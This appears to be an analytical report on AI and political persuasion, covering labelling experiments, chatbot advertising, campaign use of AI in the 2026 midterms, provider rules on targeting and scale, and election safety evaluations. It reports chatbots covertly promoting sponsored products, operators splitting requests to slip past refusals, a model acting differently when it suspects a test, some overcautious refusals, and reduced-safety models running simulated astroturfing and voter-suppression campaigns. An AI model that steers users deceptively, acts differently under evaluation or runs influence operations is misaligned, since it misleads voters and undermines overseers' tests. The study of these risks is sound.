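*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the evidence, describes an earlier experiment in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. But that experiment measured people's ratings of the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in people's views. A labelling law would also usually add an AI label to text that had no label, rather than replace a human expert's name.

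A newer experiment tested labels in conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that goal. The researchers varied only what participants saw on the screen around the conversation:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
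|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The AI label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

Afterwards, 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it. They probably learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. An AI label could matter more in a social media feed, where people may not know who or what wrote a post.

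Disclosing the chatbot's goal roughly halved its persuasive effect, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies. But the disclosure was unusually strong. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. Few newspaper readers will see anything that detailed, and the study can't show which part of the card made people more resistant.

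The experiment also didn't test whether naming the sponsor reduces persuasion, since all three groups were told only that the chatbot represented "a campaign promoting this policy". A more direct test of version C would give some readers the professor's op-ed with a line about the utility's fee and others the same op-ed without it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research suggesting that disclosure works best when it reveals an intention people hadn't already guessed. If so, the line about the fee should have more effect than a "#ad" label on an obvious advert.

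The study also suggests why sponsors hide their aims. People who learned the chatbot's goal found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, although the differences were modest. A campaign that voluntarily discloses its aims may therefore be at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't, which is a good reason to apply the rule to everyone.

### Adverts in ChatGPT and promotion inside answers

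OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that users on the Free and Go plans may see clearly labelled adverts below an answer. It says that a separate system selects the adverts and that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI doesn't allow political adverts and keeps other adverts away from conversations about politics. In October it confirmed the ban during the US midterm campaign. The wording leaves room for change, since the help page says "currently" and the company's election statement says "this cycle".

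Keeping adverts separate from answers avoids a much more powerful form of promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

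| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

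The detection score is the average share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Position alone made little difference, but active persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search engine. Hiding the intent made the promotion harder to detect but less effective, presumably because the chatbot had to be less forceful.

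The labels' effect is harder to judge. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the margins of error allow for anything from no drop to one of about 12 points. Some people may have seen "Sponsored" next to a book without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased, so the low detection score doesn't prove that two-thirds of people missed the labels.

The researchers later told participants which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to swap their book for a $1 bonus. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, even among people who had seen the labels, so the labels had apparently not made the sponsorship clear to at least some of them.

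Salvi and colleagues note that people often struggle to identify online adverts. In experiments, usually only a small minority of readers recognise sponsored news articles as advertising. Promotion inside a chatbot's answer is even harder to spot, because the advice and the sales pitch are in the same voice.

Many models will steer users toward sponsored products if the company deploying them asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. The paper found that users of twelve models could defeat such nudges with a short prompt asking for a table. The prompt is useful, but only to people who already suspect that the advice is biased.

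These results come from choices about books and flights, so they may not carry over to political opinions. Still, they support keeping paid political messages out of an assistant's answers altogether, because a label may not undo the messages' effect.

### Does a label matter if few people notice it?

If readers mostly overlook sponsorship labels, a provider might seem wrong to base its rules so heavily on them. When a utility pays a professor to write an op-ed, the piece may change about as many minds with a small-print disclosure as without one, yet a sponsorship rule would allow it only with the disclosure.

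Disclosure can be worthwhile even when it doesn't reduce persuasion, because it gives readers a fair chance to learn who is paying. Readers who remember an AI label have been informed, even if it changes nobody's mind. It is a more serious failure when readers miss a sponsorship label, because they go on believing that the professor is independent.

Disclosure also helps journalists. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* traced Clock Tower X's work through roughly 100 of its FARA filings. The Intercept (2026) used another filing to identify companies paid under the contract, including an AI chatbot firm running a mass texting campaign. Very few people who ask a chatbot about Israel will read the filings, but they can read the reporting based on them.

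To make this kind of work easier, the European Commission launched a pilot public repository of online political adverts in October 2026. It is meant to show who paid for each advert, how much they spent and where the money came from. Supporters of the price cap could use such a repository to find the utility's adverts and answer them, and a regulator could compare the declared spending with the utility's accounts.

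Even a label that few readers notice can start this process. If 20,000 people read the op-ed and 1% notice the line about the fee, 200 people know about it. One of them may be a reporter, or an opponent who has a strong reason to tell the others.

But this kind of scrutiny is slow and uneven. The Intercept's article appeared in May 2026, eight months after Clock Tower X registered. A vote on a price cap could be over in less time than that. Reporters are also much more likely to examine a $46.5 million contract with a foreign government than a small payment to a local professor.

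A provider should therefore expect its customers to put the disclosure where the intended audience will easily see it, and to treat public filings as a supplement to it. For the op-ed, that means a line beside the professor's name. A footer on a website built for chatbots doesn't meet this standard.

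## Do scale and targeting matter when the sponsor is honest?

Scale and targeting can matter even when a campaign is open about who it is. Experiments suggest that targeting matters less than people fear, because a message tailored to its reader is usually only slightly more persuasive than a good general one. Automated conversations with thousands of voters are a more serious concern. Anthropic no longer has a separate ban on targeting voters, while OpenAI restricts both targeting and scale.

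Suppose the government puts its electricity price cap to a referendum, and the utility wants to send each customer a signed letter with an accurate estimate of how the cap would change their bill. The letters would satisfy any reasonable rule on viewpoint, truthfulness or sponsor disclosure, but the utility could not use ChatGPT to write them.

### OpenAI's limits on campaign messages

OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messages covers implied as well as direct support. Besides drafting speeches that a person will deliver, campaigns may use OpenAI's products to brainstorm slogans, summarise polls and write internal memos. But nobody may use the products to:

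- produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts or adverts at scale
- write different versions of a message for different people or groups
- decide which voter or donor should get which message
- run a public chatbot that talks to voters, supporters or journalists
- connect campaign text to software that sends it out.

Human review doesn't make individualised messages acceptable. The utility would still break the rule if an employee read and corrected every letter before posting it. The rule also applies to all users, including tenants' associations and political parties.

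OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", but it tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages in bulk or automates sending them. The size of the audience matters less, so a minister can use ChatGPT to draft a speech for ten million television viewers, but a campaign can't use it for a batch of emails to 200 supporters.

OpenAI's stated reason for the ban is that society needs more time to adapt to AI. Its October election update keeps the ban in place while campaigns, policymakers and companies develop norms. That is a reason for a temporary rule, but OpenAI hasn't said how it would decide that society had adapted. OpenAI gave a more specific reason in an earlier statement, quoted by the Mozilla Foundation. It was "still working to understand" how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, a question several researchers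 have tested.

### The Model Spec's rule on targeting

OpenAI also has a rule that can apply to a single letter. Its October 2025 Model Spec tells models not to produce content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or party. OpenAI illustrates the difference with these requests:

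| Request | Intended reply |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice | Write it |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, but offer a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted |
| Posts that use the economic anxieties of 18- to 25-year-olds in Great Britain to stir anti-government feeling | Refuse, but offer posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience |
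| A 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about Candidate X | Give information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the rival, but don't tailor the persuasion to him |

The last case seems harsh, since the father is asking for help testing his own beliefs. OpenAI explains that if the model tailored its argument to him, anyone could get a targeted message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

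The rule's wording leaves it unclear whether targeting is wrong in itself or only when it exploits a weakness. The letter to the neighbour is plainly manipulative. But OpenAI's examples of forbidden requests also include a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, with no mention of a fear or insecurity. If targeting is wrong in itself, an assistant couldn't write a union a leaflet telling nurses how a candidate's hospital plan would affect their shifts. That leaflet would give nurses a reason that applies to them. It is hard to call that manipulation on Mills's account, in which a manipulator disguises bad reasons as good ones.

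OpenAI places this among its "root" rules, which neither users nor developers can override, but users can override the rule against withholding important information from readers. A model following the document would therefore write an op-ed that omits inconvenient evidence about price caps, but might refuse to write a complete and accurate letter to pensioners.

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since October 2025, adding principles for users under 18 that December (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025) and making further changes in August 2026. ChatGPT's behaviour suggests that a similar rule on targeting still applies. When the *Washington Post* asked it for campaign fundraising texts around the start of September, it replied that it couldn't write them for "a demographic group such as moms".

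### How much targeting adds

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation in their large 2025 British study of the effect of political conversations with AI. They found that it made the models about 0.4 points more persuasive on average, on a 100-point scale. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalisation added only about 4% to the effect. A campaign would gain about as much by having the same unpersonalised conversation with 4% more people.

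Studies of single messages have also found small or inconsistent gains from microtargeting, or targeting based on detailed personal data. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite three of these studies and describe the effects as modest. In one of the three, published in 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages using details about each reader. In a test of 8,587 people, the messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than untargeted ones.

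Ben Tappin and colleagues found a larger advantage in 2023, using existing adverts rather than AI-written text. They used machine learning to predict which advert would work best on whom. On average, this beat the other strategies they tried by at least 70%, but the gain appeared mainly on an immigration bill. On universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, randomly chosen messages also worked. The researchers found no evidence that matching adverts to more than one trait helped further, so a campaign may not need a detailed profile of each voter.

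Some results are more favourable to personalisation. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research on language models, cites a study in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. In a 2025 experiment with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and other researchers had participants debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds of the opponent agreeing with it more afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human debater. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it does not show how much the personal facts added.

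The average gain is probably small partly because the same evidence persuades many kinds of people. If a reliable figure on power cuts worries a pensioner, it will probably worry a student too.

These experiments compared messages for people who had already agreed to take part. Real campaigns also use targeting to choose whom to contact, which the experiments didn't test. Skipping 80,000 people who have firmly made up their minds saves money even if everyone else gets the same letter. OpenAI prohibits this use of targeting too. Exploiting a particular neighbour's insecurities also doesn't become acceptable because the average effect is small.

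### How much scale adds

Before language models, a campaign that wanted thousands of individual conversations needed thousands of hours from staff or volunteers. A chatbot removes most of that work, and it may be at least as persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), all four models tested in an August 2025 experiment changed views on immigration more than the human alternative did.

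Velez and colleagues' experiment shows how important it is to get people into such a conversation. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided participants into groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

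| Treatment | Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The one-point change in support is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The quiet chatbot had few chances to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. More exposure didn't seem to help either. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. The mentions were short, with a median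 of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

The study tested a company secretly steering its own assistant, not a campaign that identifies itself. But an honest campaign has the same difficulty getting people's attention, because few people bring up politics with an assistant. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

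A campaign can text voters first, but they still have to reply. Suppose the utility texts 100,000 people about the price cap and 2% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If each conversation were as effective as the open one in the experiment, the utility would gain about 420 votes. That could decide a close local vote but few national ones. The true figure would probably be lower, because the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people's opinions to be easy to change, and the effect might fade before polling day.

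But scale can do harm without persuading anyone. If every group with a view on the price cap sends the minister 10,000 individually worded letters, the minister's staff can't read them all, even if every signature is real. Public bodies could reduce the problem by limiting or grouping submissions, but they may need time to change their procedures. This example supports OpenAI's argument about adaptation better than the evidence on personalised persuasion does.

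### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 AI was a normal tool in American campaigns. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of respondents used it daily for work, up from 34% a year earlier. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that daily use was 64% among Republican consultants and 49% among Democrats. Republicans used AI to simulate groups of voters and predict how they would react to adverts or events. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Gemini for tasks such as coding and data analysis.

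Much of the visible use of AI was in video. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) put the number of AI-made adverts at more than 200 in October. The *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), found that Republican campaigns and allied committees produced over 80% of such adverts. Some were deceptive, such as a fabricated video released by Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say that he had only seen a farm on Instagram. A rule against fabricated evidence would cover that video regardless of how many Collins made.

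Campaigns also used AI to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), AI agents can hold thousands of conversations a day using material approved by the campaign. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, said that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. OpenAI's rules would still prohibit this. Anthropic's current policy appears to allow it if the campaign tells voters they are texting with an AI and doesn't otherwise deceive them.

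Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning his race in West Virginia, used such a service. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but saw the chatbots as a way to make people feel that the campaign was listening to them.

Campaigns only partly followed OpenAI's rules. A *Washington Post* investigation, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. A subscription alone doesn't prove a violation, since campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal work, but two of the candidates stated in their filings that they had used it for advertising. Wilson told the *Post* that people mostly used AI to write emails, adverts and scripts, and that nobody would publicize it.

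The *Post* also tested ChatGPT directly. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. About a month later, it refused the same request. It also wrote a fundraising email for a candidate and refused an identical request later that day. This inconsistency favors less scrupulous campaigns, which can ask again after a refusal that others would take as a statement of the rules.

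Enforcement had been uneven for years. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* recounts that in 2023 the *Post* got ChatGPT to write a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump. OpenAI did act against some prominent violations, and in 2024 it suspended chatbots that imitated the presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. However, the Social Science Research Council notes that the Kennedy chatbot returned after switching to another model provider.

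OpenAI set up an election "war room" in October 2026 to watch for misuse of its products (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*). Most of the evidence on campaigns' behaviour dates from before the November vote, and more may emerge from later filings and interviews. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) warned that some of the most important uses might not become known until 2027.

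### Who loses from the rules

Campaigns have long divided voters into groups. Few people object when a candidate talks about pensions at a retirement home and tuition fees at a university. Wilson complained to the *Post* that a campaign could use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. If the policy and the post are both honest, it is hard to explain why only the post is a problem.

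The best argument that scale and targeting matter is that AI makes it easy to tell each group something different in private. A utility could tell pensioners that it will use extra revenue to keep bills down and tell investors that it will use the same money to raise dividends. Reporters can attend a speech at a retirement home, but they can't see 100,000 private text conversations. The danger comes from contradictory promises and secrecy, which a provider could address by requiring campaigns to keep copies of their automated messages and publish the main versions. Campaigns could still send different letters to nurses and farmers, as long as the letters were consistent.

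Limits on volume may also favour rich campaigns. A party with a large staff can write 40 versions of a letter without AI, but a candidate with two volunteers can't. The Model Spec widens this gap because it lets the model translate, paraphrase or correct restricted text that a user supplies. A campaign with its own writers could have ChatGPT edit a letter that ChatGPT would refuse to write from scratch, although the usage policy might still forbid sending it in bulk.

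Supporters of the limits can answer that money buys an advantage with AI too. Wealthy campaigns have better voter data and can afford to send more texts, so lifting the ban might help them more than it helps small groups. But the software itself is cheap. The Republican National Committee, OpenAI's largest political customer in the *Post*'s analysis, had spent only about $9,700. Small campaigns therefore probably lose more from a ban than national parties do.

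OpenAI's treatment of lobbying in 2023 shows how a provider might distinguish between lobbying tools. The company objected to a FiscalNote product that helped well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to officials. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, OpenAI did not object to another FiscalNote product, which used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on improving their email campaigns. With advice on subject lines, people still write to their own supporters, and a small group pays much less than it would for a consultant.

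A temporary ban is also easier to defend than a permanent one. OpenAI could set a date for reviewing its ban and state publicly what evidence would lead it to relax the ban.

### What volume reveals

The strongest practical argument for a rule on scale is that a provider can measure volume from its own records, but it needs outside evidence to check a claim or find a hidden sponsor. For example, an automated system can detect when one account requests 5,000 versions of the same letter overnight. OpenAI told Semafor in 2023 that it was developing a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text.

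Volume is a poor indicator of honesty, however. Each request in the table below concerns the price-cap referendum, and the last column is based on the assumption that OpenAI's rule works as intended.

| Request | Deceives readers? | Stopped by the rule on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| One accurate op-ed, signed by the utility | No | Probably not |
| One accurate op-ed by a secretly paid professor | Yes | Probably not |
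| Fifty posts by invented residents | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 accurate letters, signed by the utility | No | Yes |

The rule gets the second and fourth cases wrong. A provider would do better to treat high volume as a reason to examine an account. A reviewer would then find one customer using fifty names in the third case, and the utility's name at the bottom of every letter in the fourth.

Someone who wants to deceive people can also keep the number of requests to the provider low by asking for one good post and having other software reword it a thousand times. Some operations don't need many texts. OpenAI found only 53 articles under the byline of the invented scholar in the Russian operation No Bell, no more than a busy newspaper columnist writes in a year.

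## What can a model judge from a single request?

A model can often tell from one request that a user wants fake people, but it can't tell whether somebody is secretly paying a real author. It should therefore refuse to invent supporters. It should help with most other persuasive writing, sometimes after asking a question or with a reminder to disclose any sponsor. In tests, recent models handle obvious requests almost perfectly and do somewhat worse when a user works up to a harmful request over a long conversation.

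### What the model sees

When someone asks ChatGPT for an op-ed, the model receives more than the request. OpenAI's Model Spec describes messages from OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, and tools such as web search. The user may also attach files. The model can usually read the earlier conversation, though ChatGPT drops part of it if it grows too long.

Any of this can give a user away. A developer's instructions might explain that the application serves a public relations firm, or an attached brief might list the professors the utility hopes to recruit. But a user who wants to hide a sponsor can leave all of that out, and the model normally has no other way to find out:

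- who is paying for the text or directing it
- whose name will appear on it, and where
- what the user will change before publishing it
- what the same person has requested from other accounts.

The model has even less information when a developer's software sends the requests. OpenAI says the assistant then has "no way of knowing" whether there is a separate end user. Developers can also add replies to the conversation that the model never wrote. An operator could use this to make it look as if the model had already agreed to write on behalf of invented residents.

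### Clear, ambiguous and missing cues

The requests below all concern the electricity price cap.

| Cue | Request | Possible honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fifty posts by made-up residents that look spontaneous | Almost none |
| Clear | An op-ed for a professor to sign, leaving out the utility's fee so that readers won't know | Almost none |
| Ambiguous | A letter to the minister from a pensioner who lost power | The user is the pensioner, or is helping a relative |
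| Ambiguous | Ten versions of one letter in different styles | A residents' group wants its members to choose one |
| Ambiguous | Tweets from fictional voters reacting to a debate | The user teaches a class on propaganda |
| Absent | An accurate op-ed against the cap | The user opposes the cap |

The clear cues concern who is speaking or what the user wants to hide, and they would be just as clear in a request supporting the cap. The number fifty matters less than it seems, since a campaign that asks for fifty slogans probably wants to pick the best one. The problem with a request for text from fifty residents is that the residents are invented.

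The pensioner's letter is ambiguous because the same words are honest if the pensioner and the story are real, and a fabrication if the utility plans to send them under an invented name.

The fictional voters come from a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its July report on that model's abilities and safety. The test asked for tweets reacting to a debate, written as a set of fictional personas. The model declined, explaining that the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing. Anthropic counts this as an improvement on the previous model. Declining is sensible when someone wants tweets ready to post, but it would frustrate the teacher. The model could have given both users a description of how different voters might react, which is useful in a classroom and takes more work to turn into posts for fake accounts.

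### When the honest and dishonest requests are identical

Suppose an employee of the utility sends this request:

> Write a 700-word op-ed against the proposed cap on electricity prices. Argue that it would leave too little money to maintain the power lines. Use the outage figures in the attached file.

The utility may publish the article under its own name (version A) or pay a professor to sign it (version C). The request, the file and the finished article are the same either way, and the employee may not yet know which the utility will choose.

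A more capable model wouldn't solve this problem. A test might contain 100 copies of the request from version A, which the model should accept, and 100 from version C, which it should refuse. A model that accepts everything gets 100 of the 200 right, and so does a model that refuses everything. A model that refuses 30% at random gets about 70 right in version A and 30 in version C, which is again about 100. Because nothing in the requests distinguishes the two versions, no model can be expected to get more than half right.

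When a model can't tell whether someone requesting an op-ed has a secret sponsor, accepting the request is better than refusing it. If 1,000 people ask and ten have a secret sponsor, refusing them all blocks 990 honest articles to stop ten deceptive ones, and those ten people can try another model. The model can apply a sponsorship rule only when something in the conversation reveals the sponsorship. Otherwise, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation.

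### Five possible replies

Besides writing the text or refusing, a model can ask who will sign it, add a note about disclosure, or offer an honest version of what the user wants.

**Asking who will sign** is worthwhile when the answer would change the reply, as with the pensioner's letter. OpenAI already tells its models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, mainly so that they don't misunderstand a task. A determined operator will lie, but a junior employee may not have realised that the professor's fee matters. A false answer also gives investigators better evidence of intent. The model should ask for the user's role, not their name, because a dissident may have good reason to stay anonymous. If software is sending the requests, there may be nobody to answer.

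Asking for material is often better than asking for a promise. If a user claims that the fifty residents are real, the model can ask what each of them said. A residents' association could paste in the comments, while the utility would have to make them up. The comments would be better evidence than the user's word, though not proof. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model released in September, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

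A disclosure line suits an op-ed that an outside expert will sign. If the user has mentioned a fee for the article, the model can draft the line itself. If not, it can add a note after the article. For an op-ed about a price cap, the note could read, "If anyone with a stake in the price cap paid for this, say so beside the author's name." An expert who wasn't paid can ignore the note. The model shouldn't put a funding statement in the article without knowing the facts, because "the author received no payment" could be false. It also shouldn't add the note to every campaign post, or people will stop reading it.

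The model can offer the user an honest way to make the same case. Instead of writing as fifty residents, it can offer a post signed by the utility or an invitation for customers to send in their own experiences.

A model can refuse only part of a request. When a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which Anthropic notes would have worked just as well outside the novel. The model also has to be careful about how it explains a refusal. In another test, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time, but while doing so it described how someone could compile one.

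These replies fit the four versions of the utility's argument as follows. Version C appears twice because the user may or may not mention the fee.

| Version | What the model sees | Best reply | How the user can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true op-ed, signed by the utility | An ordinary request | Write it | No need to |
| B: signed op-ed with an invented figure | A figure without a source, or a request to make one up | Correct it or ask for a source, and don't invent one | Add the figure afterwards |
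| C: true op-ed by a secretly paid professor, fee not mentioned | An ordinary request | Write it, with a note about disclosure if an expert will sign | Ignore the note |
| C: the same, but the user asks to hide the fee | A plan to deceive readers | Offer the op-ed with a disclosure line, and refuse to hide the fee | Start again without mentioning the fee |
| D: fifty true posts by invented residents | A request for fake people | Refuse, and offer a signed post or an invitation to real customers | Ask for one resident at a time |

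The last column shows a serious weakness. A request for one post by "a local resident" looks exactly like a request from a real local resident, so an operator can remove a clear cue by splitting up the work. The operator can also learn from a refusal which words to avoid. Anthropic says that persistent operators continuously test its safeguards, and enforcement reports describe refused users who came back with milder requests, including one who wanted a campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

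Refusals still have some use, because asking for fifty residents separately takes longer than asking for them together and leaves fifty requests for an investigator to find.

### Tests with obvious requests

A good test has to count both the legitimate requests a model refuses and the harmful requests it accepts. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Anthropic's election test has 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

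Anthropic also simulates longer conversations in which a user gradually pushes for more. In April, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of simulated influence operations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. In July, the company introduced a separate set of long conversations about elections. Anthropic says the set has 12 scenarios, including one in which the user wants to package fabricated election claims as viral content. Testers run each scenario ten times, varying the simulated user and conversation length, for 120 conversations in total.

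The results below are from the September system card, for models without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app.

| Model | Harmful requests declined | Legitimate requests refused | Appropriate responses in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% |
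| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 88% |

The small differences in the last column mean little. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, yet their scores are five points apart, and Anthropic gives margins of error of four to six points.

The averages also don't show where the failures are. A score of 91% could come from occasional failures in every scenario or from almost constant failure in one. The second would be worse, because an operator needs only one approach that works reliably. Publishing the score for each scenario would show which pattern is behind the average.

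Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports that the model did worse in long conversations about influence operations. On elections, the model scored slightly below Opus 5, but within the margin of error, and it still rarely refused benign requests.

### Why high scores overstate success

Anthropic based its 600 prompts on how people use Claude, but it sorted them into harmful and legitimate before the test. It could do this only for requests that have a right answer. The op-ed that could be version A or version C has no right answer, so it can't appear in either group.

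Suppose a tester did include such requests, half from honest users and half from dishonest ones, and the model got everything else right. Its expected score would fall from 100% to 95% if these requests made up a tenth of the test, and to 75% if they made up half, even though the model would be no worse than before. A tester can therefore conclude from a score near 100% that a model recognises obvious cases, but not how often it helps a hidden sponsor.

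The same caution applies to wrongful refusals. A model that refuses none of 300 legitimate requests could still refuse up to about 1% of similar ones, and a much higher share of harder ones. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found a much higher refusal rate for an older Claude model, which shows how much the result depends on which legitimate requests a tester chooses. Testers also need to repeat each request, since ChatGPT has both accepted and refused the same campaign email.

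An older independent test, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used harder prompts and produced lower scores. It checked 16 models against their developers' published rules. For OpenAI's Model Spec, the researchers had a model write test prompts for 46 rules, kept 20 for each, and had other models judge the replies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average, but it followed the rule against political manipulation less often.

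Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts likely to produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so that result doesn't mean GPT-4.1 broke the rules in a fifth of ordinary conversations. They used 20 prompts per rule, so each reply moved the score by five points. The judges also sometimes followed a rule's wording too closely. They marked down replies that explained how to perform CPR because the rule on imminent danger told models to give only generic advice. A judge could make a similar mistake with a vague word like "manipulate" and count an ordinary persuasive speech as a violation.

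Policy changes can also make a test out of date. One of Anthropic's long scenarios involves psychographic voter targeting, which means tailoring messages to people's personalities and values. The company's usage policy no longer separately bans such targeting, so unless the scenario breaks another rule, Anthropic will need to change what it counts as an appropriate response.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during a general audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These weren't election tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour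 changed. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, their refusal scores will look better than their performance with real users.

### Can a model run a campaign by itself?

Recent models can carry out most of an influence operation in a simulation if Anthropic has reduced their safety training, but the normal versions refuse.

Anthropic first tested this in April. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards and training were in place. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and a preview version of Mythos completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

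In July the company made the test harder. A model now has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social networks. It finds phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts, writes posts, reads the replies and tracks its results. The simulated networks ban accounts and limit how often accounts can post, and the operator may change the goal halfway through. In one scenario the model runs an astroturfing campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other it looks for divisions to inflame between groups of citizens.

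The table shows each model's median score, out of 32 points, over eight attempts at the highest difficulty. All the models are versions with reduced safety training.

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

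Mythos 5.1's scores are in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk threshold for manipulation. A model reaches that threshold if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also win people's trust and change their long-term beliefs without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score and because other copies of Claude played the people it tried to influence.

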